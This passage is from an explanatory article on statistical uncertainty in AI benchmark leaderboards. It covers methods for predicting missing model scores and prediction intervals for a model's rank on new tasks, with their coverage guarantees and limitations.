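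Calibration on known cells supports a guarantee for other known cells chosen at random. That guarantee does not automatically extend to the empty cells, because the known cells over-represent popular models and benchmarks. Many of the scores also come from developers, who choose which results to publish. If developers tend to leave out disappointing results, errors on the unpublished scores could be larger.

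Intervals could also cover 90% of scores overall while missing every score on some benchmarks. An average benchmark has about 20 known scores, less than 1% of the total, so this could happen on 13 average-sized benchmarks at once. Separate margins for each benchmark would be difficult to provide, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos include benchmarks with as few as eight known scores, and a finite 90% margin needs at least nine. Separate margins for groups of benchmarks, such as mathematics or coding, would be more practical.

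Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested the method on 27 models using only models released earlier to make the predictions, which is closer to how people would use it. The median error for a typical model was 9.2 points with one of its scores revealed, 4.8 points with five and 2.6 points with ten. But these medians count each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 40 known scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 40 errors is only about the 35th percentile of the errors on the 30 hidden scores. The 2.6-point figure therefore understates the typical error on benchmarks the model hasn't been run on.

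A predictor that has memorized published results could also make the intervals too narrow. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.5 predict scores from a few similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points without them. They note that the names may let it recall leaderboard results. If so, its errors would be smaller on published scores than on new ones, and a margin calibrated on published scores would be too small for new ones.

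### A model's rank on the next task

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use the task as the unit of analysis. They predict where a model will rank among its competitors on a new task from the same distribution. A task can be a whole data set, so even the observed ranks are uncertain. For each task, they compare every pair of models with a statistical test and use the results to derive a confidence interval for each model's true rank.

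For each model, the method sorts the lower ends of the confidence intervals across all the tasks, and separately sorts the upper ends. The model's prediction interval runs from one of the smaller lower ends to one of the larger upper ends. It can miss the model's true rank on a new task if the confidence interval for that task doesn't contain the true rank, or if that confidence interval extends beyond the prediction interval. The guaranteed coverage is 1 minus the probabilities of these two events.

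Neuhof and Benjamini set the two probabilities to 0.05 and 0.5 for TabArena, a leaderboard that compares 44 prediction methods on 51 tabular data sets. The intervals they display therefore have guaranteed coverage of only 45%. Each interval runs from the 13th smallest of the 51 lower ends to the 39th smallest of the 51 upper ends.

Actual coverage is probably much higher than the 45% lower limit, because the confidence intervals for single tasks usually include more than the true rank. In simulations with independent models, no ties and the second probability set to 0.5, average coverage was between 73% and 99%. It was highest when each task had little data, which made the confidence intervals wide.

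A test on real language models was less informative. Neuhof and Benjamini built intervals from 47 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and checked them on the other ten. Coverage was at least 45% for all 15 models, but with only ten subjects, a model with a true coverage of 40% would still have a 37% chance of reaching 45%.

Setting both probabilities to 0.05, for example, would give a 90% guarantee with 51 data sets. The interval would then run from the smallest lower end to the largest upper end, so a single unusual data set could make it very wide. With fewer than 39 data sets, the same setting would make every model's interval cover the full range of ranks.

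The guarantee applies to each model separately, as an average over tasks. It doesn't extend to a model that someone picks because it came first, and Neuhof and Benjamini point out that their task-level intervals don't support such a selection either. The average can also hide differences between kinds of task. Two of the leading methods on TabArena, RealMLP and CAT, have identical prediction intervals, but RealMLP's rank is more certain on regression tasks, where the outcome is a number, and CAT's on tasks with several categories.

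Someone with a new regression problem would want an interval based only on regression tasks. Neuhof and Benjamini compute such intervals for 18 tree-based methods, using 13 regression data sets. They choose the data sets by type and warn that choosing them by their results would require separate data. But 13 data sets are too few for a 90% guarantee. The method can exclude ranks at both ends only if the second probability is at least 2/14, or 14.3%. With the first set at 5%, the highest possible guarantee is about 81%.
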